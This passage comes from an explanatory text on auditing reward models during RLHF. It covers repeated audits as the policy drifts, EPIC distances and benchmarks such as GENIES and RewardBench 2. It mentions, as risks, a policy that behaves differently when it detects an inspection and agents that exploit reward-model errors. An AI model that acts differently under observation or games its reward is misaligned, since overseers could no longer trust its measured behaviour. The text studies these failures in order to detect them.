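- The team should pick the attempts from recordings after they have happened, since a policy that can detect an inspection may behave differently during it, as in the absent-supervisor test.
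- Labels that the team later uses to train the reward model can no longer test it.

### Repeating the audit as the policy changes

An audit measures the reward model's accuracy on the policy's behaviour at the time. Suppose 4% of the comparisons in the first audit involve the wrong mug and the model always gets them wrong, while it gets 94% of the others right. Its overall accuracy is $0.96\times0.94$, or about 90%. The policy then trains on the model's scores until 40% of comparisons involve the wrong mug. Accuracy falls to $0.6\times0.94$, or about 56%, although the reward model hasn't changed.

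Tien and colleagues measured this effect with EPIC, a distance between two reward functions that ignores shaping and scale. The distance depends on the states and actions used to compute it. On those from reward learning, the models trained on noisy preferences were closer to the true reward than a model trained on noise-free preferences. On the states and actions that the policies reached in RL, the noise-free model was closer. An audit on the original data would therefore have picked the worse reward models. Adding a penalty for leaving the original data didn't solve the problem. The agent exploited the combined reward, and performance got worse.

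In the drawer experiments, wrong-drawer failures grew with KL divergence at every checkpoint, so a language-model team could schedule its audits by KL and a robot team by amount of practice. Five audits of 50 pairs would require 250 comparisons. The team must collect fresh attempts from the current policy for each audit, and it should keep the previous policy so it can return to it if accuracy falls.

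### Benchmarks for transfer to harder domains

Researchers can measure transfer to a domain only if they have labels for it, so benchmarks use a target domain that has labels and withhold them during training. Clymer and colleagues did this for language models in *Generalization Analogies* (2023). They built 69 pairs of source and target domains in eight categories, trained reward models on the source and tested them on the target. The 15 hardest pairs form the GENIES benchmark. The reward models favoured responses that resembled ordinary internet text, rather than learning to judge whether a response followed the instruction. Methods that worked on the models' internal representations generalised better than standard fine-tuning but still often failed. The models are now several generations old, so the benchmark's design is more useful today than its scores.

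Later work found more encouraging results when the target is a harder version of the same task. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun et al., 2024) trained reward models on the easier levels of a mathematics benchmark and used them to judge solutions to harder problems. With human supervision on the easy problems only, a 34-billion-parameter model reached 52.5% on a standard test set when the reward model chose among 1,024 attempts at each problem. The rule for a correct step in mathematics is the same at every level, so this is covariate shift at most, and an easier case than judging a different kind of quality.

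*RewardBench 2* (2025), by Malik and colleagues, tests reward models on new prompts in areas such as factual accuracy and following precise instructions. Models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. Part of that drop comes from the format, because the model usually must pick the best of four responses instead of two, which lowers the score for guessing from 50% to 25%. Malik and colleagues report that the scores correlate well with results when the reward models are used. However, Luo and colleagues cite two other 2025 studies in which accuracy on fixed comparisons only imperfectly predicted behaviour after training.
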